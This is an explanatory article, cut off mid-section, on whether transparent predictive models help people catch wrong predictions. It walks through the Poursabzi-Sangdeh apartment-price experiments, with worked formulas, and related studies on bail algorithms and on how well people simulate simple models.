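# Transparent Models and Whether People Catch Their Wrong Predictions

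## Why a visible model might help people catch its errors

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. It uses facts about a case to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as the price an apartment will sell for or the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. In many settings where such models matter, the estimate is only advice, and a judge, doctor or buyer decides whether to follow it.

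Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to build models whose workings people can follow. One of the field's main promises is that this will help people catch a model's mistakes. Every model makes some, and a person who can see how it reached an answer seems better placed to notice a wrong one than a person who sees only the answer. Researchers have proposed many interpretable models but run relatively few experiments on whether the promise holds. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested it on 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices. They found, to their surprise, that seeing a model's workings could make people worse at correcting its large errors.

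### Reading a small model

Suppose an agency wants to set nightly prices for holiday cottages and has a table of past lettings. Each row is a cottage and each column is a fact about it, which the field calls a feature: floor area, number of bathrooms, distance to the sea and so on. A linear model, as Molnar, in *Linear Regression*, defines it, predicts the target as a weighted sum of the features. The weights are the model's coefficients, and a fixed starting amount, the intercept, completes the sum. An invented model with two features might look like this:

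nightly price = €30 + (€1 × square metres) + (€25 × bathrooms)

For a cottage of 80 square metres with one bathroom, the predicted price is 30 + 80 + 25, or €135 a night. Each coefficient has a simple meaning. If two cottages are the same size but one has an extra bathroom, its predicted price is €25 higher. This reflects a pattern in past lettings, so an owner who installed a bathroom would not necessarily earn €25 more a night.

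The cottage model is sparse, meaning that it uses few features. Sparsity matters here because people can handle only a few things at once. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the old estimate of about seven, give or take two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts a definition under which a model is "simulatable" if a person can reasonably inspect the whole of it and calculate its output for a given case. The cottage model easily meets this definition. A linear model with hundreds of features would not, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out, even though each line of its arithmetic is as simple as the lines above.

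The customer has a clear model if the agency publishes the formula and the coefficients next to each price, and a black box if it publishes only "€135". According to Rudin, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It draws on more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could interpret the formula if the company released it. The same model can therefore be clear to one person and a black box to another, which is what makes a fair experiment on transparency possible.

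### What advocates expect the user to gain

A second cottage has 40 square metres and four bathrooms. The model prices it at 30 + 40 + 100 = €170, more than the cottage twice its size. A customer with the black box sees only the €170, which is an unremarkable price for a cottage. A customer with the clear model can work out the price in advance. This customer has checked that the formula weighs sensible things in sensible proportions for ordinary cottages, and so has grounds to accept its prices for those. For this cottage, though, the customer can see that €100 of the price comes from bathrooms, and that the formula adds €25 for each one regardless of how little floor space is left.

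Seeing the rule should let a person predict the model's output, which should help them learn where the rule is sound and notice the exceptions. The example shows one weakness in this reasoning. The four bathrooms are listed in the table, which a customer with the black box can also read. The clear model adds the route from that odd fact to the bad price, which helps only if the customer looks at the odd fact.

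Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is probably the best-known advocate of building models that are clear from the start. In a 2018 paper, she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should stop using black boxes where an equally accurate clear model exists, as it often does for tables of meaningful features. Part of her case is that a wrong entry is hard to trace through a formula nobody can see. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries in a 130-item form, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) extend the point to models used in conditions unlike those in their data, where users need to troubleshoot "in real-time" and find this much harder with a black box.

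The 2021 paper states as a principle that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and people may well decide not to trust the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also lists, among the uses of interpretability, helping people who receive a model's output know when to trust it and when to override it.

Some of the strongest evidence for these arguments comes from people who build models. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. Switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. That is a good reason for engineers to prefer clear models. But those engineers had many rounds of work and a professional interest in finding faults. A customer looking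 at one price on a screen has neither, so it is an assumption that clear models would help customers catch errors too.

### The contrary expectation

Understanding a calculation can also make its result easier to accept. A person who has followed each step and found it reasonable has a reason to believe the answer, even if it is wrong. For example, a reader who thinks one euro per square metre and €25 for a bathroom are fair may accept the result of €170 without asking whether the parts of the calculation make sense together for one small cottage.

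When planning their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that understanding a model better might help people correct its mistakes, or might lead them to follow it more closely because its workings make sense. They therefore preregistered (put on record before collecting data) only the hypothesis that the amount of correction would differ between displays, without predicting the direction. In the published version of the paper (2021), they add that their intuition at the time favoured the clear model.

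Advocates of clear models have raised a similar worry about explanations added to black boxes after the fact. Much of Rudin's 2018 paper criticizes these explanations because they may misdescribe the calculation, and Rudin and colleagues warn that they can give the black box authority it has not earned. A clear model's coefficients are the calculation, so they can't misdescribe it, but they might persuade readers just as well, depending on how readers respond. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, a 2026 paper, presents a method for showing how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The paper offers this as an aid to auditing individual predictions but cautions that the method may "lend unwarranted confidence to automated decisions".

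Experiments with other kinds of disclosure give some support to the worry. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw its recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as coloured highlights on the words that had most influenced the recommendation. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

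Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same pattern among 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict on the price, with or without a written explanation. The other half also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical data alone. This second group followed more of the correct advice (74.7% versus 69.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8% versus 41.9%). Neither study showed participants a complete formula, so both apply to clear models only by analogy.

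### The broken-leg problem

The model gets the four-bathroom cottage wrong because of an odd combination of facts that it does use. Models also fail when they lack a decisive fact. This is called the broken-leg problem, after an example in Dawes, Faust and Meehl's (1989) comparison of expert judgment with statistical formulas. A formula may be very good at predicting whether a person will go to the cinema in a given week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a thigh bone and is in a full-length cast should ignore its prediction. For the cottage, the missing fact might be that a storm took off the roof last night.

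Perhaps the strongest argument for a visible model is that its formula shows what it leaves out. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which does not consider the seriousness of the defendant's current charge. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but she suspects that many do not know it is missing. If they could see the formula, they would know, and they would also have some idea of how far to adjust, because the coefficients show how much the other facts count.

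Knowing that a fact is missing does not settle whether to override, however. Some arithmetic shows how demanding the choice is. Suppose a question has only two answers, and the model is wrong on a share w of the cases. A person overrides a share c of its wrong answers and a share d of its right ones. Each override of a wrong answer produces a right one and each override of a right answer spoils it, so the person gains w × c and loses (1 − w) × d. Overriding pays only if

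c / d > (1 − w) / w

For a model that is right three times in four, the right-hand side is 3, so the person must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold rises with the model's accuracy, reaching 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time.

The used-car experiment shows how people can override an AI and end up less accurate. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since correct advice was three times as common, they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but they rejected wrong advice at only about 1.4 times the rate of correct advice, and they needed three times the rate to break even. They were right in roughly 64%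 of trials, when agreeing with the AI every time would have made them right in 75%. When people estimate a price instead of choosing between two answers, the effect of an override also depends on how far off the new estimate is, but overriding still helps only when that estimate is closer to the truth.

Judges face the same difficulty with real defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where an algorithm recommended release or detention and judges could overrule it. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most chose which recommendations to overrule no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overruled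 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones. On average, the rate of pretrial misconduct among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release.

The more and less successful judges both had access to facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and mental health. The more successful judges seem to have picked out the facts that mattered. In a survey, they put weight on things like drug use and the ability to pay bail, while the less successful judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. The less successful judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony. All the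 judges had reports listing the information the algorithm considered about each defendant. The study had no comparison group without these reports, so it does not show whether they helped, but they were not enough to make most judges good at choosing exceptions.

### Varying the display and measuring behaviour

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think there is no answer to the general question of whether clear models are more interpretable and whether interpretable models are safer to use. In their view, interpretability is a latent property that nobody can adjust or measure directly. An experimenter can change the number of features, the visibility of the coefficients or the layout of the screen, and then record what people do. Interpretability is a name for whatever connects those changes to people's behaviour, and different changes may affect different behaviours in different ways. A regulator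 who wants to know why a bank refused a loan may need something quite unlike what a data scientist needs to debug the model behind the refusal. On this view, a designer's feeling that a display is easy to understand is weak evidence until somebody has watched people use it.

They chose three behaviours that interpretability researchers often promise. Simulating is guessing what the model will predict before seeing its prediction. Following is keeping one's own estimate close to the model's when doing so is beneficial. Correcting is noticing that a prediction is badly wrong and giving a more accurate estimate, which a person can do without knowing why the model went wrong. Skill at one of these behaviours doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, a customer may correctly calculate the €170 price of the four-bathroom cottage and pay it without noticing that the price is wrong.

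## How the apartment-price experiments isolate the effect of seeing the model

A clear model is hard to compare with a black box because the two usually differ in more than visibility. The black box often uses more features and gives different predictions, so a person who treats the two differently may just be reacting to the predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem by building two linear models of apartment prices that gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment in the study. They showed the coefficients to some participants and hid them from others. Experiments 1 and 2 both use this design, with New York prices in the first and much lower prices in the second.

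### The five groups

The main 2 × 2 design has four groups, which differ in whether the model uses two or eight features and whether participants can see its coefficients. A fifth group estimated prices without a model, as a baseline. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance in their arithmetic, patience or knowledge of property.

| Group | Features in the model | Coefficients | Participants, Experiment 1 | Participants, Experiment 2 |
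|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | 2 | visible | 248 | 150 |
| CLEAR-8 | 8 | visible | 247 | 150 |
| BB-2 | 2 | hidden | 247 | 147 |
| BB-8 | 8 | hidden | 256 | 151 |
| No model | none | none | 252 | 152 |

The 1,250 participants in Experiment 1 and the 750 in Experiment 2 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 97% for earlier work. Each received a flat $2.50. Nobody could take part in both experiments.

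Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment: its floor area, total number of rooms, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, maintenance fee, time on the market, distance from the subway and distance from a school. In the four model groups, arrows ran from the facts that the model used to a box labelled "model". Participants with a black box therefore knew which facts went into the prediction, but not the coefficients that determined how much each one counted.

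### What participants did

Participants began with several pages of instructions. For the clear groups, these included a plain-English explanation of the formula. Before continuing, all participants had to answer a multiple-choice question about how many of the eight facts the model used.

Participants then practised on ten apartments in random order. For each one, those in the model groups saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and learned the actual selling price. This gave them some experience of how accurate the model was. The no-model group did the same without a prediction.

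The test used twelve new apartments. For each one, participants in the model groups went through three steps:

1. They looked at the apartment and the model, and guessed what the model would predict. They answered on a slider running from $0 to $3 million and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.
2. They saw the model's prediction next to their guess and rated their confidence that the model was right.
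3. They estimated what the apartment had actually sold for and rated their confidence in that estimate. Their guess from the first step and the model's prediction were still on the screen.

The no-model group only estimated the selling price and rated their confidence. Participants never saw the actual prices during the test, so they couldn't learn from feedback that the model had begun to go wrong.

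Asking participants to guess the model's prediction first made the experiment a little unlike ordinary use, since a home buyer who looks up an automated valuation would rarely try to predict it. Guessing made participants think about the model before they saw its prediction, and it left a number on the screen that might influence their final estimate, so the fourth experiment removed this step.

### Two formulas, one set of predictions

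The researchers started with apartments sold on the Upper West Side of Manhattan between 2013 and 2015, as listed on the property website StreetEasy. They fitted a model to the two most predictive features, bathrooms and square footage, using ordinary least squares. This method chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. They then replaced each coefficient with a round number within a quarter of a standard error of the estimate, a small change relative to the statistical uncertainty. The result was:

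price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

A separately fitted eight-feature model would probably have had different coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and would have priced many apartments differently. To keep the models close, the researchers carried over all three numbers from the first formula and fitted only the six remaining coefficients. After rounding, the longer formula was:

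price = two-feature price + ($90,000 × bedrooms) − ($25,000 × total rooms) − ($200 × days on the market) − ($110 × each dollar of maintenance fee) + ($100,000 × miles from the subway) + ($100,000 × miles from a school)

Both models explain 82% of the variance in selling prices, which means each model's squared errors add up to 18% of what they would be if it predicted the average price for every apartment.

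The two models' predictions still differed, so the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 before showing it and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions matched. For one practice apartment, the two-feature model predicts $940,000 and the eight-feature model predicts $850,600, but participants with either model saw $900,000.

As a result, people in CLEAR-2 and BB-2 saw the same apartment, arrows and prediction, but only the CLEAR-2 group saw the coefficients. Any difference in behavior larger than chance would explain must therefore come from the display. The comparison between two and eight features is less well controlled, because only participants with the two-feature model saw facts that their model did not use. Those six facts gave them a possible reason to override it, as in the broken-leg problem.

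### An ordinary apartment and an odd one

Apartment 8 in the test is an ordinary two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,240 square feet. Apartment 12 has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The table shows the calculations from both formulas for each apartment.

| Term | Apartment 8 | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms × $350,000 | 2 → $700,000 | 3 → $1,050,000 |
| Square feet × $1,000 | 1,240 → $1,240,000 | 726 → $726,000 |
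| Fixed adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| **Two-feature prediction** | **$1,680,000** | **$1,516,000** |
| Bedrooms × $90,000 | 2 → $180,000 | 1 → $90,000 |
| Total rooms × −$25,000 | 4.5 → −$112,500 | 4 → −$100,000 |
| Days on the market × −$200 | 14 → −$2,800 | 17 → −$3,400 |
| Maintenance fee × −$110 | 906 → −$99,660 | 444 → −$48,840 |
| Miles from the subway × $100,000 | 0.178 → $17,800 | 0.121 → $12,100 |
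| Miles from a school × $100,000 | 0.225 → $22,500 | 0.101 → $10,100 |
| **Eight-feature prediction** | **$1,685,340** | **$1,475,960** |
| **Prediction on the screen** | **$1.7 million** | **$1.5 million** |

Apartment 8 sold for $1.7 million, so both models were almost exactly right. The six extra terms nearly cancel out, adding only $5,340 in total.

The two-feature model overprices apartment 12 because of its bathroom term. It would price the apartment at $816,000 with one bathroom instead of three. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, although they must take up space that would otherwise be a living room or a larger bedroom. As a result, the model prices apartment 12 only $164,000 below apartment 8, which has one more bedroom and 514 more square feet. The eight-feature model does little better because, although it includes the number of bedrooms, it has the same bathroom term.

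The researchers designed apartment 12 after looking at the model's coefficients and noticing that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms. Anyone who looks at the coefficients can find this weakness, which supports the claim that clear models help the people who build and test them. The experiment tests whether participants notice it while pricing one apartment after another.

### Choosing the apartments

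The researchers used a sampling procedure to choose the ordinary apartments, because picking them by hand might have made the model look unusually good or bad. They drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments from those on which the two models agreed, and sorted the model's errors within each set from largest to smallest. They then averaged the sorted errors across the sets to get a typical pattern of ten errors, from pricing an apartment $500,000 too low to pricing one $300,000 too high. For each error in the pattern, they randomly chose two apartments with a matching error, one for practice and one for the test. They repeated this last step until neither the practice set nor the test set contained more than three apartments with the same numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

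The models made sizable errors even on apartments with ordinary combinations of features. Across the ten such apartments in the test, the two-feature model was off by about $178,000 on average and the eight-feature model by about $183,000. Participants were usually less accurate than the model, so following it was a good policy on average, but it was not the best choice every time. For example, the two-feature model priced one ordinary three-bedroom apartment $560,000 too low.

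The last two test apartments were the unusual cases. The researchers wanted a real apartment that both models overpriced by the same large amount, but their data contained none. They used two apartments that each met part of the requirement:

- Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model showed $1.2 million and the eight-feature model $1.1 million. Its known price makes it possible to measure participants' accuracy, but the different predictions rule out a fair comparison of how far people with two and eight features moved away from the model.
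- Apartment 12 was invented. Both models showed $1.5 million, so the researchers could compare all four model groups. But it has no actual price, so nobody can calculate how accurate the participants were.

The researchers are confident that $1.5 million is too much for apartment 12. The sale of apartment 11, which was slightly larger but had one fewer bathroom, supports this view because it sold for less than half that price. However, the size of the error on apartment 12 is unknown.

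These two apartments always came last. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, so seeing a mistake early could have affected participants' answers about the ordinary apartments.

The practice phase gave no warning of the bathroom problem. Only two practice apartments had more than one bathroom, and the model priced both too low, by $470,000 and $260,000 with the two-feature formula. A participant might have concluded from them that the model undervalued apartments with several bathrooms. Participants had to rely on common sense about homes to catch the error on apartment 12.

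### Three measures of error

The analysis uses four prices for each apartment. Let *m* be the model's prediction, *g* the participant's guess of that prediction, *p* the participant's own final estimate and *a* the actual selling price. The three measures are absolute gaps, so they ignore which number is higher:

- simulation error = |*m* − *g*|
- deviation = |*m* − *p*|
- prediction error = |*a* − *p*|

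Suppose an imaginary participant in CLEAR-2 gives the following answers.

| | Apartment 8 | Apartment 11 | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction (*g*) | $1,500,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Model's prediction (*m*) | $1,700,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Own final estimate (*p*) | $1,600,000 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Actual price (*a*) | $1,700,000 | $649,000 | none |
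| Simulation error | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deviation | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Prediction error | $100,000 | $251,000 | cannot be calculated |

This participant predicts the model's output fairly well. On apartment 8, a smaller deviation from the model's prediction would have brought the final estimate closer to the truth. On apartment 11, the model's prediction was $551,000 too high, and the participant's deviation of $300,000 reduced the error to $251,000. A small deviation therefore counts as following good advice on ordinary apartments, while a large one counts as correcting bad advice on unusual apartments.

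Deviation is an imperfect measure of correction because it doesn't show which way a participant moved. Someone who priced apartment 12 at $1.8 million would also have a deviation of $300,000, despite moving further from any plausible price. The researchers therefore used the signed difference, *p* − *m*, in their fourth experiment. For Experiments 1 and 2, the average estimates help show the direction when read alongside the deviations.

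Deviation also does not show why a participant's price was close to the model's, since the participant might have had that price in mind all along. In the first version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used deviation as their measure of "trust". The later name avoids assuming that participants whose prices were close to the model's had trusted it.

Because the model's price was rounded on the screen, a participant who calculated the formula exactly and entered the full answer would still have a small simulation error. Over the ten ordinary test apartments, this error averages about $27,000 for the two-feature model and $31,000 for the eight-feature model.

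### Planning and analysing the comparison

With four model groups, three measures and twelve apartments, a researcher could search the results for a striking comparison and present it as the one they had planned to test. Preregistration makes this harder because readers can check which comparisons were planned in advance. Before Experiment 1, the researchers registered the open question about correction and two directional predictions. They predicted that people would simulate the clear two-feature model best, and that on ordinary apartments people would follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box. They also registered a plan to examine prediction error, but didn't predict a direction.

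The test of the prediction about following the model compares CLEAR-2 with BB-8, which differ both in whether the coefficients are visible and in the number of features. Advocates would consider these the most and least interpretable models, so comparing them is a good way to look for any benefit at all. But a difference between these two groups alone would not show which factor caused it.

Each participant priced ten ordinary apartments, and those ten answers are related. Someone who thinks all New York apartments are wildly expensive may overestimate every one. Ordinary regression assumes that errors are independent. *Chapter 7 Linear mixed models* explains that this means knowing the error in one observation doesn't help predict the error in another. Treating the answers as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

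The researchers dealt with this by using mixed-effects models. In simplified form, such a model splits each measurement into three parts:

measurement = average for the group + participant's usual difference from that average + remaining error

The middle part accounts for each person's tendency to stray far from the model or stay close to it. The comparison between groups then depends mainly on the number of participants, so asking each person about more apartments cannot substitute for recruiting more people. For apartments 11 and 12, each participant gave only one final estimate, so the researchers used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them.

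The researchers used a small pilot study to choose the size of Experiment 1. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of at least $50,000 in average deviation between CLEAR-2 and BB-8, which is about 4% of the average selling price of $1.2 million. The experiment would be more likely to miss a smaller difference, so a null result would not prove that the displays have exactly the same effect. The target applied to ordinary apartments and did not guarantee the same sensitivity for the single answer about apartment 12.

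Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released their data and the code for every figure and statistical test, so other researchers can check these choices or try different ones.

### Why Experiment 2 divided prices by ten

Participants in Experiment 1 might have relied on the model because they did not know what New York apartments cost, or accepted $1.5 million for apartment 12 because any price there seemed possible. Experiment 2 tested this by changing the description of the neighbourhood and dividing selling prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought prices close to the US median.

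The two-feature formula became:

price = ($35,000 × bathrooms) + ($100 × square feet) − $26,000

Apartment 12 now came to $151,600. The researchers also divided the other coefficients by ten, except the one for the maintenance fee. The fee itself was already ten times smaller, so its contribution to the price shrank by the same factor. The proportions stayed the same, and apartment 12 was as unusual as before.

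For Experiment 2, the researchers based their registered prediction on the results of Experiment 1 and a small pilot with the lower prices. They predicted that people with a clear model would correct its large errors less, and that this effect would be stronger for apartment 12 than for apartment 11. Experiment 2 is a more demanding test of that claim than Experiment 1 because the researchers had committed to a direction in advance.

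### What the design gives up

The tight control narrows both experiments to one task, one type of model and people with no particular expertise. An estate agent might notice at once that three bathrooms are unusual in 726 square feet, with or without seeing the coefficients. A doctor or judge would also have longer to learn how a model behaves than someone who uses it for twelve apartments in a single session.

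The flat payment gave participants no financial reason to be accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers with good reputations are about as attentive and honest as participants from other common sources. Random assignment also spreads careless participants across the groups. But a page of coefficients takes more effort to read than a plain prediction, so low motivation could affect the clear-model groups more. A bonus for accurate estimates would help test this.

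The black box was also simpler than many real ones, since it was a linear model with its coefficients hidden. The researchers reply that participants had no reason to think it was linear and could have imagined something as complex as a neural network. This is a fair answer for a study of how people respond to hidden workings, but it leaves open how they would respond to a complex model that made different kinds of mistakes, or to one that was more accurate than any clear alternative. A more accurate black box would have made the experiment more realistic, but it would also have made it impossible to separate the effect of the display from that of the better advice.

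The most serious limitation for studying error correction is the small number of unusual cases. Recruiting more participants gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to apartments 11 and 12, but does not show how they would respond to other kinds of error. Both apartments have too many bathrooms, the model overprices both, and the warning sign in each is a number that every participant could see.

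## Whether people can predict what the model will say

Seeing the coefficients made the two-feature model much easier to predict. It didn't help with the eight-feature model and may have made that model harder to predict. The table shows each group's average simulation error over the ten ordinary test apartments. Simulation error is the gap between the model's prediction and a participant's guess of it.

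| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| BB-2 | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| BB-8 | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $261,000 | $26,000 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that the CLEAR-2 group would do best. Its average error was about twelve standard errors below that of the other three groups in Experiment 1 (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and about ten below in Experiment 2 (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). A standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone tends to produce, and researchers usually take a gap of more than two as evidence of a real effect.

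Someone who guessed $1.25 million for every apartment in Experiment 1 would have been off by $390,000 on average. Every group did better than that, so every group had learned something about the model. Working out the two-feature formula exactly would have left an error of only about $27,000, because of rounding on the screen. The CLEAR-2 group's average error was almost five times that, so many people in the group must have been estimating roughly or not using the formula at all.

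In Experiment 1, showing the coefficients reduced simulation error by $74,000, or 36%, for the two-feature model, but error was $22,000 higher with visible coefficients for the eight-feature model. The effect of transparency depended on the number of features, and this interaction was far larger than chance would explain in both experiments (F = 41.48 and F = 43.14, both p < 0.001). Averaged over the two models, transparency reduced simulation error in Experiment 1 (F = 12.57, p < 0.001), but all of the benefit came from the two-feature model.

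The harm from visible coefficients with eight features is less certain. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that CLEAR-8 participants did worse than the other three groups together (t(994) = 7.96 in Experiment 1 and t(594) = 7.23 in Experiment 2). But those three groups include CLEAR-2, whose low errors widen the gap, so the fair comparison is with BB-8 alone. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference between CLEAR-8 and BB-8 is roughly two standard errors in Experiment 1 and three in Experiment 2. The harm is probably real, but it is smaller than the gain with two features.

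### The arithmetic each display requires

Test apartment 4 has two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. A CLEAR-2 participant can predict the model's price by multiplying the bathrooms by $350,000 to get $700,000, multiplying the square feet by $1,000 to get $1,140,000, adding the two amounts, and subtracting the fixed $260,000. The result is $1,580,000. Many people could do these four operations in their heads, and someone who rounds will still get close to the $1.6 million that appeared on the screen.

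A CLEAR-8 participant has the same sum to do and six more products to work out:

| Feature | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 2 × $90,000 | +$180,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 × −$25,000 | −$112,500 |
| Days on the market | 93 × −$200 | −$18,600 |
| Maintenance fee | 863 × −$110 | −$94,930 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.122 × $100,000 | +$12,200 |
| Miles from a school | 0.278 × $100,000 | +$27,800 |

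The full calculation takes sixteen operations, including awkward ones such as 863 × 110. The six extra amounts nearly cancel out, lowering the price by $6,030 to $1,573,970, which also appears on the screen as $1.6 million. For all ten ordinary apartments, the rounded prediction is the same with or without these amounts, so a CLEAR-8 participant could have ignored six of the coefficients and still predicted the model's rounded prices perfectly.

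Participants could not have known this, and several of the extra amounts are large enough to seem important. Someone who added the $180,000 for bedrooms and then stopped would have guessed $1,760,000, which is $160,000 above the displayed prediction. Stopping partway through the calculation can therefore give a less accurate guess than stopping earlier. The deduction for each room might also have put people off, since most would expect more rooms to raise the price. The formula includes this deduction because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which it counts separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the negative coefficient may have confused people.

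BB-8 participants could not try to calculate the model's prediction, so they could only form an impression from the ten practice predictions and those shown after each guess. This may be why they did slightly better than the CLEAR-8 group, but the experiments did not record how participants arrived at their guesses.

### Learning the formula

A pilot for Experiment 3 suggests that people can learn a short formula and apply it from memory. For each apartment, participants first estimated the sale price without seeing the model, then saw the model and its prediction and could revise their estimate. The CLEAR-2 group's first estimates were closer to the model's predictions than those of the other groups (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers had expected first estimates to be similar in every group, because nobody had yet seen the prediction for that apartment.

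Every group had seen the model's earlier predictions, so seeing them cannot explain the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that CLEAR-2 participants learned the values of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot from earlier apartments and used them on later ones. Two round numbers are much easier to remember than eight coefficients with different signs. But the pilot didn't test memory, so participants may have retained only a rough idea of what a bathroom or a square foot was worth.

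These first estimates were the participants' own opinions of the price, so the formula seems to have changed how they valued apartments as well as what they expected from the model. This would usually help, because the model was more accurate than most participants. But a person who has learned to value every bathroom at $350,000 will overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms before seeing any prediction, and may then take the model's similar price as confirmation. The pilot result doesn't show whether this happened.

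The drift was a problem for Experiment 3, which needed first estimates that the model had not influenced. The researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model.

### Simulating rules, trees and neural networks

The apartment experiments compared only two sizes of one type of model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied complexity in smaller steps, using lists of rules that recommended meals or medicines depending on the conditions. The recommendations were for imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In separate tasks, participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and decided whether changing one fact would alter the result.

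More complex rules made people slower. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. But none of the changes in complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Differences in effort may explain why this seems to conflict with the poor results of the CLEAR-8 group. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They also analysed only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. Participants in the apartment experiments did not have to show that they could use the formula, and could put the slider anywhere they liked. A longer rule probably makes people slower if they are determined to get the answer right, and less accurate if they are not.

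Some people struggle even when they have a worksheet that sets out every step. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people three small models that answered yes or no:

- a decision tree, which is a branching chart of simple tests
- a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the apartment formula into a probability
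- a small neural network, which feeds the results of three weighted sums into a final one

The models had between two and five inputs, labelled only with letters. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a blank for each product and total. They then said how the model's answer would change, if at all, after a small change to one input. The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

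| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after one input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Of the three models, the logistic regression is most like the apartment formula. If everyone either calculated correctly or tossed a coin, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% calculated correctly. For the tree, the figure is 54%. The regression's advantage over the neural network on the original case was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets were so similar.

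Trees have an advantage over linear models here because a reader needs to follow only one path through a tree, while every term in a linear model counts in every case. A long path can still be laborious, and Slack and colleagues found that people's accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations on the path rose. They found no clear trend in accuracy for the other two models they tested, though people generally took longer with more operations.

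### Working-memory load

People using a visible model have to do the sums and also keep the model's parts in mind, a demand psychologists call working-memory load. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) studied this load in *COGAM*, using models of Boston house prices. Of the 1,858 people who attempted their survey, 398 passed a chart-reading test and then saw one of three displays.

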